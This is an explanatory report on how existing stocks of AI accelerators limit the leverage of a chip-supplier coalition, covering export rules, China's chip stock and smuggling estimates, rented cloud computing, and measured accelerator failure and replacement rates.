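# How Long Existing AI Chips Limit the Leverage of Chip Suppliers

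## What control over chip supply can and cannot reach

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. A few firms, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, make the advanced ones, and governments now use this concentration to decide who may buy them and on what terms. Some researchers propose going further by offering new chips to countries that adopt shared rules on AI, including rules about who may rent computing power. A country that refused would get no new advanced chips, but it could keep using the ones it already owned. How much it lost by refusing would depend on how quickly those chips broke down, went out of use or fell behind newer ones.

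### The hardware and who makes it

Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s. The figure depends on numerical precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to the research group Epoch AI's primer *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chips differ so much that analysts often convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of one H100. The conversion needs a stated precision because a chip can compare well with the H100 at one precision and badly at another.

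Accelerators need other equipment to do useful work. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a page in the DGX GB200 manual, lists what one rack (a cabinet a little over two metres tall) contains. Its 18 compute trays are servers, each with four accelerators and two general-purpose processors. Nine more trays hold switches that carry data between the accelerators. Power shelves convert the incoming current, pipes bring liquid coolant to metal plates on the chips, and fans cool the remaining parts. The rack's 72 accelerators and other equipment draw about 120 kilowatts, whereas racks in data centres without AI hardware commonly use 10, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A data centre holds many such racks and has its own power connection, backup generators and outdoor cooling plant.

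Even after buying accelerators, owners need a supply of many other parts, because a working accelerator can sit idle when a switch, pump or power unit fails. Sellers who hope to control chips after the sale can often locate a large data centre, as other outsiders can, because its cooling plant is visible on satellite images, but locating it does not give them the power to turn it off.

A few companies dominate several stages of AI chip supply. Epoch AI's primer reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that joins processor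 and memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

A buyer whom these firms turn away therefore has few alternatives. The main one is Huawei, a Chinese company that built a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

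### Selling chips on condition

Customer-screening (know-your-customer) rules require cloud and data-centre operators to establish who their customers are, often including who owns them, and to report certain uses, such as very large computing jobs for foreign clients. Banks have similar duties under money-laundering law. The reason for extending these duties to computing is that someone who cannot buy chips can rent them, even from another continent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such checks, along with chip registries and chain-of-custody records, in a plan for halting large training runs.

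Screening customers in one country does little if they can move to another country that doesn't screen them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls a country that offers itself as such a destination a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A compute haven would weaken the security of the states with rules and take business from their cloud companies. Those states therefore have a motive to act together, and if they include the chip suppliers, they also have a means. In this section, "the coalition" refers to these states acting together, and a "holdout" is a jurisdiction that has AI chips but does not apply the rules. The coalition's "supply leverage" is the pressure it can exert by granting, refusing or attaching conditions to sales of chips, parts, service and software.

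Belfield's own proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of the treaty bars parties from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the chip agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to states that fell short of its safeguards, and a new International AI Agency would help shape those safeguards and monitor compliance. The safeguards would cover much more than customer screening. Belfield's programme for domestic regulation, which the agency would harmonise across countries, includes risk assessments before the largest training runs, protection of models against theft, and outside safety tests. The part closest to screening is notifying the government of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs,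 with usage reports to auditors added later.

Members would deny non-participants bulk supplies of the newest data-centre chips and the very advanced equipment for making them. The restrictions would mostly not cover ordinary electronics and small-scale computing, and a state that later came into compliance could ask the members to reassess. Belfield thinks the active participation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough, because those countries house the firms that nobody can readily replace.

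The plan would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, then security features in the hardware. The fourth stage would withhold chips from states outside the agency. One of the security features is remote enforcement, in which a chip slows or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed permission. This would give suppliers leverage over chips they had already sold, but only those made with the feature. Plans for registering or altering older chips have their own problems.

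Belfield concedes that the scheme would reward smuggling, home-grown chip industries and research into methods that need less computing. It would also divide the world into states that may have a powerful technology and states that may not, which is an old complaint about the nuclear treaty. On smuggling, Belfield replies that current export controls already create the incentive and that the amounts are small. The amounts no longer look small, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing capacity at the end of 2025.

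Nobody has adopted the Secure Chips Agreement, but the United States has begun on its own to tie chip sales to screening. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows case-by-case approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Among other conditions, the seller must certify that the recipient will screen its own customers rigorously, and must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

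A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", a regulatory score that combines a chip's speed with its precision. The January rule puts the H200's score below 21,000, so the threshold is more than 570 such chips, a small fraction of a large data centre.

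Both rules are narrower than a shared screening regime, since one government wrote them and they aim chiefly at a particular set of customers. The November rule nevertheless claims to cover chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving the restricted customers after the original sale, the operator needs a licence. A data centre that was already serving them must obtain one within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty for misusing existing chips is therefore losing access to future ones. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The Bureau also lists import restrictions among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Those could hurt a country that has all the chips it wants, but they are ordinary trade pressure and do not depend on control of the chip supply.

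### Stock and flow

Suppose a holdout has 100,000 working accelerators and plans to buy another 50,000 next year, but the coalition refuses to sell them. The holdout ends the year with about a third fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, though it still has its original 100,000, less any that failed or went out of service.

The 100,000 chips are a stock, a quantity that exists at a given moment. The 50,000 a year are a flow. Write *K* for the installed stock, *I* for the inflow over a year from every source, and *d* for the fraction of the stock that permanently stops working or that owners retire in a year. Then, roughly,

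change in *K* over the year = *I* − *d* × *K*.

Refusing to sell chips can at most cut *I*, the inflow of new chips, to zero, though it may not achieve that if the holdout can smuggle chips or make its own. With no new chips, the stock shrinks only at *d*, the rate at which existing chips fail or are retired. The coalition may be able to raise *d* by withholding spare parts, repairs and software, while the holdout will try to lower it by repairing broken machines and keeping ones it would otherwise have replaced.

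Chip suppliers have the most leverage over countries that have yet to build much computing capacity. A newcomer with 1,000 chips that is refused an order for 50,000 loses 98% of its prospective capacity, and may well agree to screen its customers to get the order back. Suppliers have less leverage over countries that bought early, which gives a government that expects a refusal a reason to do so.

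AI chips can be reused after each computation, so the nuclear comparison is least helpful here. Belfield likens chips to uranium because both are scarce inputs that a few suppliers could regulate, but a reactor uses up its fuel, and a country cut off from fuel will eventually have to shut the reactor down.

### What people mean by a chip's lifespan

Belfield responds to the problem of early buying by arguing that state-of-the-art chips "are hard to stockpile" because older generations go out of date within years or even months. A company that cannot keep buying would therefore soon be unable to compete at the frontier. Whether this answers the problem depends on what going out of date involves, and people who quote a chip's lifespan often mean different things by it.

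A chip's physical life is how long its owner can keep it working. It depends on how often parts fail, whether the owner can repair or replace them, and whether usable software remains available.

Economic life is how long running the chip earns more than it costs, given the alternatives open to its owner. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released in 2020. A company whose data centre has reached the limit of its power supply may therefore scrap working A100s to free electricity for B200s. A holdout that cannot buy B200s may find its A100s worth running for years longer. Economic life thus depends partly on the supply policy itself, so a figure from an American cloud company's accounts may not hold for a country under embargo.

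Frontier life is the time from a chip's release to the last leading AI model trained on it. Epoch AI counts a model as leading if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. Frontier life is measured for a chip design, starting when the design goes on sale rather than when a given buyer installs it. It also reflects what the best-supplied developers choose to use. When they switch to newer chips, the old ones leave frontier training "even while remaining in wide use", according to Epoch AI's primer.

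Belfield's remark about stockpiling is plausible as a claim about how long chips stay useful at the frontier, but it gives no reason to expect a holdout's data centres to stop running. Someone who reads that AI chips last only a few years, and concludes that a holdout will have none left a few years after sales stop, has probably mistaken the chips' frontier or economic life for their physical life. It is also a mistake to conclude that refusing to sell new chips achieves nothing because some ten-year-old chips are still running.

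### Counting what remains

A holdout's stock also looks different depending on the measure. The simplest measure is the number of working chips, or their total in H100-equivalents if the stock is mixed. A second is the holdout's share of world computing capacity. A third is which models the holdout can train or run with the stock, and how many users or tasks those models can serve.

A holdout's share of the world's computing power can fall while what it can do with its chips increases. Suppose the holdout has 100,000 H100s, none of which fails, and the world has a million H100-equivalents in total. The holdout's share is 10%. If the world total then doubles while the holdout gets no new chips, its share drops to 5%. If researchers also publish methods over the same period that halve the computation needed for a given result, the holdout can do with its 100,000 chips what would once have taken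 200,000.

The right measure depends on the purpose of the screening rules. If the worry is that an unscreened developer in the holdout will match the leading companies' largest training runs, the natural measure is the holdout's share of world capacity. If the worry is that a customer will rent enough computing power for a particular harmful task, what matters is whether the holdout's machines can do that task, regardless of how large everyone else's data centres are.

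## How many chips are outside a coalition, and how more arrive

Nobody keeps a full count of AI chips, so estimates of how many exist start from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and Epoch AI converts that revenue into a number of chips. It first splits the revenue among chip models, using executives' comments on earnings calls about which products were selling. It then divides each model's share by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts. For 2024, it puts the price of an H100 or H200 between $25,000 and $32,000, so a billion dollars of revenue from these chips represents about 31,000 to 40,000 of them.

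In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model is fairly close to those figures, at 4.3 million and 2.5 million, but the method is less reliable for other companies. For Huawei, whose chips matter most if sales to China stop, Epoch AI simply combines outside analysts' volume estimates.

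Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the resulting database, converts chip counts to H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. It counts all delivered chips, including those not yet plugged in and those since retired. Epoch AI thinks including retired chips makes little difference, because sales have grown so fast that chips from the last two years make up most of the total.

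When the database opened in January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The total is much higher now. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the cumulative total has grown as fast as sales, about 2.5 times a year, it will be near 50 million at the end of 2026. That figure is an extrapolation, and the end of 2025 is still the latest date for which the world and Chinese totals can be compared.

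### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* roughly estimates from customs records that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18%, or 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, is spread across all other countries, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which Belfield's plan needs as members. A coalition of the United States alone would therefore leave 28% of world capacity outside. If countries holding most of the 18% also joined, not much more than China's 10% would remain outside.

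These shares describe where chips went, not who owns them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they run data centres in many countries. If one of those countries became a holdout, the coalition would still have authority over the American companies that own some of the chips there.

China is the natural main case, whether or not it would refuse shared screening rules, because it has by far the largest stock outside the United States and has been under chip export controls since 2022. Ten percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies about the same total, though both estimates come from Epoch and probably share some inputs. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, offers two more. One adds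 up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and Western cloud access to reach 2.7 million. The other, 2.8 million, is based on how much computing China's AI companies would need for the work they seem to be doing. The second author knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The ChinaTalk totals are higher than Epoch's partly because they include computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

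The 2 million can be split roughly by origin. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has officially sold China about 400,000 H100-equivalents since 2022, and its median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. Based on a ratio in its smuggling study, legal purchases and domestic production together come to about 1.2 million. Subtracting Nvidia's official sales leaves about 800,000 from Huawei and other Chinese designers. Each of these numbers is uncertain, so the split could easily be off by a few hundred thousand.

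Much less data is available for other countries. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales category, which covers projects that other governments champion, brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Gulf states are also investing in AI, but public estimates of their stock of chips are hard to find.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. At $40,000 a chip, that would buy 300,000 chips. Megaspeed serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and US authorities are investigating whether some of its chips went on to China. An import figure for Singapore or Malaysia may therefore include chips that have since left the country,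 and it certainly includes many that customers abroad use.

### The age and type of China's chips

American export rules have changed several times since 2022, and Nvidia designed new chips to fit them, so China's stock is a mixture of models that were each sold for a year or two.

| Chip | When it reached China | Rough quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 10–20% of Nvidia's A100 sales before the controls |
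| Nvidia A800 and H800, variants of the A100 and H100 made for China | Late 2022 to October 2023 | About 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in that period |
| Nvidia H20, a much slower Hopper chip | February 2024 to April 2025 | About 1 million in 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | From summer 2026 | About 10,000 each at several large companies |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Mostly 2024 onwards | 200,000 of the 910B in 2024 |
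| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |

Chip counts are a poor measure of the computing power Nvidia has sold to China. Analysts think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, but all its official sales to China from 2022 to the end of 2025 total only 400,000 H100-equivalents, so an H20 must count for well under half an H100.

Most of the stock is recent. Smuggled and Chinese-designed chips make up perhaps 1.4 million of the 2 million, and nearly all of them arrived in 2024 or later. Estimates of when the stock will wear out should count from those dates, not from 2020, when the A100 came out. The designs are older than the chips, but that is less of a handicap than it sounds. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in the world still relied mainly on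 Hopper chips in December 2025.

### Licensed sales

An H200 can enter China legally only if Washington and Beijing both allow it. Washington now allows H200 sales within limits, under a January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security that also covers weaker chips, including the H20. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are shipped to China. Washington still bars sales of Blackwell chips to China.

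Officials seem to have been keen to use the new policy. They approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The head of the Bureau also pressed staff to approve licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing has been more reluctant than Washington. Li (2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026) notes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of them must stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia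 chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Chinese officials reportedly want companies to run models on domestic processors and keep any H200s for training.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200 and the H20, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. So at the end of 2026, American policy permits these sales, Chinese policy heavily restricts them, and Nvidia has no current plans to make any.

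The published numbers are hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for roughly 100,000 chips at ordinary prices, but a Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 would be worth about $15 billion. Nvidia may have booked other sales earlier or not booked them yet, or one of the figures may be wrong. If the stockpile is that large, letting it into mainland China would add nearly a third to the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, since an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. The chips are already in Chinese territory, though American officials might still find a legal way to block their shipment to the mainland.

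Beijing also has less to lose from a refusal to sell, because it turns away most of the H200s on offer. Chinese companies still want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, and servers with smuggled Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. A refusal would mainly hurt these companies, and it would change policy only to the extent that they could persuade their government.

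Companies can also legally buy weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card slow enough to comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders may not all be delivered, and the card is far less capable than an H200. Still, a coalition that withheld only the most advanced data-centre chips, as Belfield proposes, might allow these sales.

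### What China can make

Epoch AI has noted that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. It now expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Chinese AI chip production has two main constraints, memory and processor manufacturing, and memory is probably the tighter one. Huawei cannot finish an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory, and the main suppliers are South Korean and American. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is trying to fill the gap, and how many Ascend chips Huawei can produce in 2027 and 2028 will depend heavily on whether CXMT succeeds. In processor manufacturing, China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its factories make fewer and slower processors than TSMC does. Their existing machines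 also need foreign servicing.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's chip deficit will persist, and most of the estimates agree. IFP calculated that if the United States exported no AI chips to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much computing power as China that year. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

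The case for a faster catch-up depends heavily on imports. IFP found that the 31-fold advantage would shrink to less than fourfold if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. In its most aggressive export scenario, China would end up slightly ahead. Foreign memory could also narrow the gap by letting Huawei complete more chips. A coalition of suppliers could withhold both the chips and the memory, so the evidence for catch-up is weakest when the coalition refuses to sell. The main exception would be faster progress at CXMT, which could speed up the catch-up without these imports.

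However, the stock of chips can grow even while the deficit persists. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5 times a year, as total sales have, it will be about six times larger in 2028 than in 2026. Even if Huawei's output fell from 4% of Nvidia's to 1% over those two years, it would still rise by about half in absolute terms.

4% of Nvidia's output is also a lot by Chinese standards. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold roughly 7 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. If it sells 20 million in 2026, about double its likely 2025 total, Huawei's ceiling is 800,000, or 40% of everything China had at the end of 2025. The true figure may be well below that, but even 400,000 would replace a lot of broken chips.

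### Smuggled and second-hand chips

Smuggling is the only source of chips that exists because of refusals to sell. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The bottom of the range is fairly solid, because indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000. Everything above that is an allowance for undetected smuggling, and the median of 660,000 depends on how much of it one assumes.

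Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would be around 85,000 chips from Malaysia alone at $35,000 each, a typical price for an H100 with its share of the server. The mismatch could have other causes, since customs agencies often disagree about where goods came from, but it is large.

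Because most of this trade took place in 2024 and 2025, the median works out to about 330,000 H100-equivalents a year. It is unclear whether the trade would continue at that rate under a coalition. More governments would be looking for diverted chips, and a chip registry would make it easier to notice when chips were missing from an inventory. But the tripling of the H200's unofficial price shows how much buyers will pay when legal supply is short.

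The ceiling on Huawei's output and the median estimate of smuggling add up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, more than half of China's stock at the end of 2025. Half that amount would still be more than a quarter of the stock. If the coalition refused to supply any chips, China's stock would not shrink at these rates unless a very large fraction of its chips left service every year. A smaller country with no chip industry and no established smuggling trade would be in a much weaker position.

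Used chips add little to these flows at present, because their owners are keeping them. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, will retire no chips in 2026, since customers still want the older ones. For 2023, however, it assumes that the company scrapped or sold half of a fleet of 17,000 older and mostly weaker chips.

The supply of used chips could become large around the end of the decade. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan between three and six years, and the 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025 will reach six years between about 2028 and 2031. If one in ten of them reached a holdout, that would be 400,000 chips. For China, the trade would mostly be illegal, since American re-export rules treat a used H100 much like a new one, so it would overlap with the smuggling estimates. Countries that face no controls today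 could buy used chips openly, probably at low prices, until the coalition acted.

### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia can train a model on it without adding to the stock of chips in China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were in commercial clouds that outside customers could use. Chinese customers used no more than a fraction of these, and no public source establishes exactly how large that fraction was.

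Financial forecasts give some indication of the scale of rented computing. The investment bank Jefferies thinks that November's American rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At current Blackwell prices, that is about a million chips or somewhat more, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The conversion is crude, because the revenue includes networking equipment and the rule also makes it harder to sell to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) for any purpose. But it suggests that rented computing may be growing each year by as much as China's entire domestic stock at the end of 2025. Renting may also explain why leading Chinese models show signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, which China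 cannot legally import.

Until November, renting chips was largely legal, because American controls covered moving a chip but not using one remotely. The new rule requires licences and makes overseas data centres with Chinese customers identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. ChinaTalk had argued that without some customer screening, the American government could not know how much computing China was using.

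Chinese companies own some of the computing capacity abroad, including whatever part of their H200 allowance they must keep off the mainland. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply these companies anywhere in the world. But data centres that had already received chips without a valid licence could keep using and servicing them until further notice, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

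Rented computing is much easier to take away than chips in the renter's own country. A cloud company can close an account in a day, and if the host country belongs to the coalition, its government can order the company to do so. A holdout that relies on foreign data centres could therefore lose much of its computing long before any of its own chips wore out. How much it lost would depend on whether countries such as Malaysia and Singapore joined the coalition, and on how well their cloud companies checked who was behind each account.

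## How often accelerators fail

A chip stays available to the customer who owns it until it breaks permanently or the customer retires it, whereas a cloud company can cut off a foreign customer's access to rented chips by closing the account. Published failure rates range from under 1% a year to 5% a month, mostly because people counted different events as failures.

The most common event is an interruption, meaning anything that stops a computing job. Some interruptions come from faults that need repair, which keep a server out of service until someone resets it, reseats a cable or changes a part. Occasionally the operator permanently replaces an accelerator. Most published figures count interruptions because they are the easiest to log. Only replacements count directly toward *d*, the yearly loss rate, and even they overstate it if someone later repairs the removed accelerator.

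### What breaks

An accelerator module is a board with a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, circuits that regulate power, and connectors to other chips. Solder joints hold the parts in place and carry current between them. Any of these can fail, and so can the module's firmware.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) counts errors over two and a half years on Delta, an academic supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 448 A100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes) had 8,863 memory-management errors, the largest group, but many of these may have come from bugs in users' programs. The GPUs also had 3,857 errors in a small co-processor that takes over some of the driver's work, 1,922 in the links between chips, 77 in communication with the unit that manages power, and only 34 memory errors that the chips could not correct.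 Servers lost contact with a chip altogether ten times, which often happens because a connector is loose or repeated heating and cooling has damaged a contact.

Delta's 608 H100s had a different pattern of failures over their first 146 days. The co-processor failed only three times and the links never did, which Cui and colleagues attribute to tighter packaging and better drivers. But an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 10 years of operation, compared with once every 32 years for an A100. Most of the difference probably comes from memory capacity, since these H100s have 96 gigabytes and the A100s have 40. Cui and colleagues also suspect that the H100's lower signalling voltage makes errors more likely, and that its larger number of memory stacks makes it harder to cool.

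Heat can also damage the rest of the module. Its materials expand by different amounts as they warm up, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints between them. High temperatures speed up corrosion too. A chip that runs hot, or that often switches between idle and full load, should wear out sooner than one that stays cool under a steady load. The best evidence for an effect of temperature comes from Titan, an older supercomputer discussed below.

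### How a chip survives an error

Memory cells in an AI chip occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or back. The chip stores extra bits that let it correct a single flipped bit, and detect but not correct two at once. When an A100 or H100 finds an error it can't correct, it ends the program that was using the bad data and stops using that part of memory. At the next reset, it replaces the faulty row of memory cells with a spare, and the chip returns to full capacity.

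Spare rows eventually run out. Both the A100 and the H100 can replace up to 512 faulty rows, even though the H100 has more memory to protect. On Delta, the H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors, and in eight cases the faulty row couldn't be replaced because no suitable spare was left. A chip can often keep working after that with the bad section of memory switched off. Cui and colleagues found that the recovery mechanisms dealt with 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s.

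Earlier chips handled memory errors less well. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 of Nvidia's older Volta chips, which had no spare memory rows to replace faulty ones. An uncorrectable memory error on a Volta chip stopped the job and left the chip unusable until someone reset it.

Resets also clear most errors outside the memory. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), the Delta study's preprint, reports that operators let other jobs on the server finish, then reboot it and run a health check. If the server passes, it takes new jobs. Otherwise, they test the chip further and replace it if necessary. The average time out of service was 0.88 hours for an A100 server and 2.2 hours for an H100 server, although single incidents lasted 19 and 23 hours.

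This downtime reduces usable capacity without reducing the stock of chips. In a simulation, Cui and colleagues found that a month-long job needing all 608 H100s would require about 31 spares, or 5%, to keep running 99.9% of the time. A holdout that wanted to train large models would have to keep a similar share of its chips in reserve, but those chips would still work.

### Meta's Llama 3 run and the "9% a year"

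The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these, for firmware upgrades and similar work. The other 419 occurred about once every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A press report, *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, gives the two counts people usually quote: 148 interruptions from GPU failures (including the links between chips) and 72 from GPU memory.

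Scaling those counts up to a year gives the figure of 9%:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09.

The 9% figure is the rate of interruptions per GPU per year, not the chance that a GPU will die within a year. Meta did not publish what happened to the chips afterwards. Some may have needed only a reset, some a repair, and some may have been dead. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, but this is weak evidence that the faults were minor, because Meta's software can remove a server automatically whether its chip is dead or had a passing error.

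One bad chip can also cause several interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later Meta training run on about 32,000 GPUs, in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. Counting each interruption as a separate failed server would have overstated the number of faulty servers by about five times.

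The later run also had a lower interruption rate, at 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Memory accounted for 22.9% of the later interruptions and faulty processors for 7.4%, so the calculation that gave 9% for Llama 3 gives about 3% for the later run. The GPUs had the same type of memory in both runs. Meta attributes the drop in processor faults to fixes for particular problems and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation reduces interruptions by taking suspect chips out of use, so the interruption rate can fall while the number of idle chips rises.

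Meta's research clusters had far more interruptions for their size. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running, cites a Meta figure that a job on 1,024 GPUs runs for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure stops it. That is about one failure per GPU every 11 months. If each failure had destroyed a chip, a cluster would have needed as many new chips as it had GPUs in that time.

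*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes what Meta does with failed hardware. It covers 11 months on two clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s, where average utilisation stayed above 80%. Software checks every server at least every five minutes. A server that fails a check leaves the pool, either immediately or when its current job ends. It returns after technicians or software have fixed it and it passes every check.

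### Delta's six replacements

Delta is one of the few modern systems whose operators have published how many accelerators they replaced. They replaced four A100s in 895 days because the chips would no longer start up, and two H100s in 146 days because of memory errors that spare rows could not fix. The machines ran for 11.7 million GPU-hours in total, or about 1,335 GPU-years, so the replacement rate was

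6 ÷ 1,335 ≈ 0.45% a year.

Chance could easily have made the number of replacements three or ten instead of six. If replacements happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16% to 0.98% a year. The H100s alone had a rate of 0.8%, but with only two replacements, the interval runs from 0.1% to 3%. The Delta data are therefore too sparse to show whether H100s or A100s last longer.

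Errors can be far more common than replacements. Delta's A100s had 14,821 critical errors, but its operators replaced only four chips. Its H100s had uncorrectable memory errors at a rate of about 10% a year, close to the 9% from Llama 3, while the replacement rate was under 1%.

Delta's chips were under less strain than many commercial ones. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. Liquid cooling kept average temperatures to about 40°C, and none of the chips went above 49°C. A company that trains models around the clock in an air-cooled hall might well have to replace more chips. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) compares memory errors on 10,693 chips of the A100's generation across Delta and two other supercomputers, because a single system's hardware settings and workloads can bias the results.

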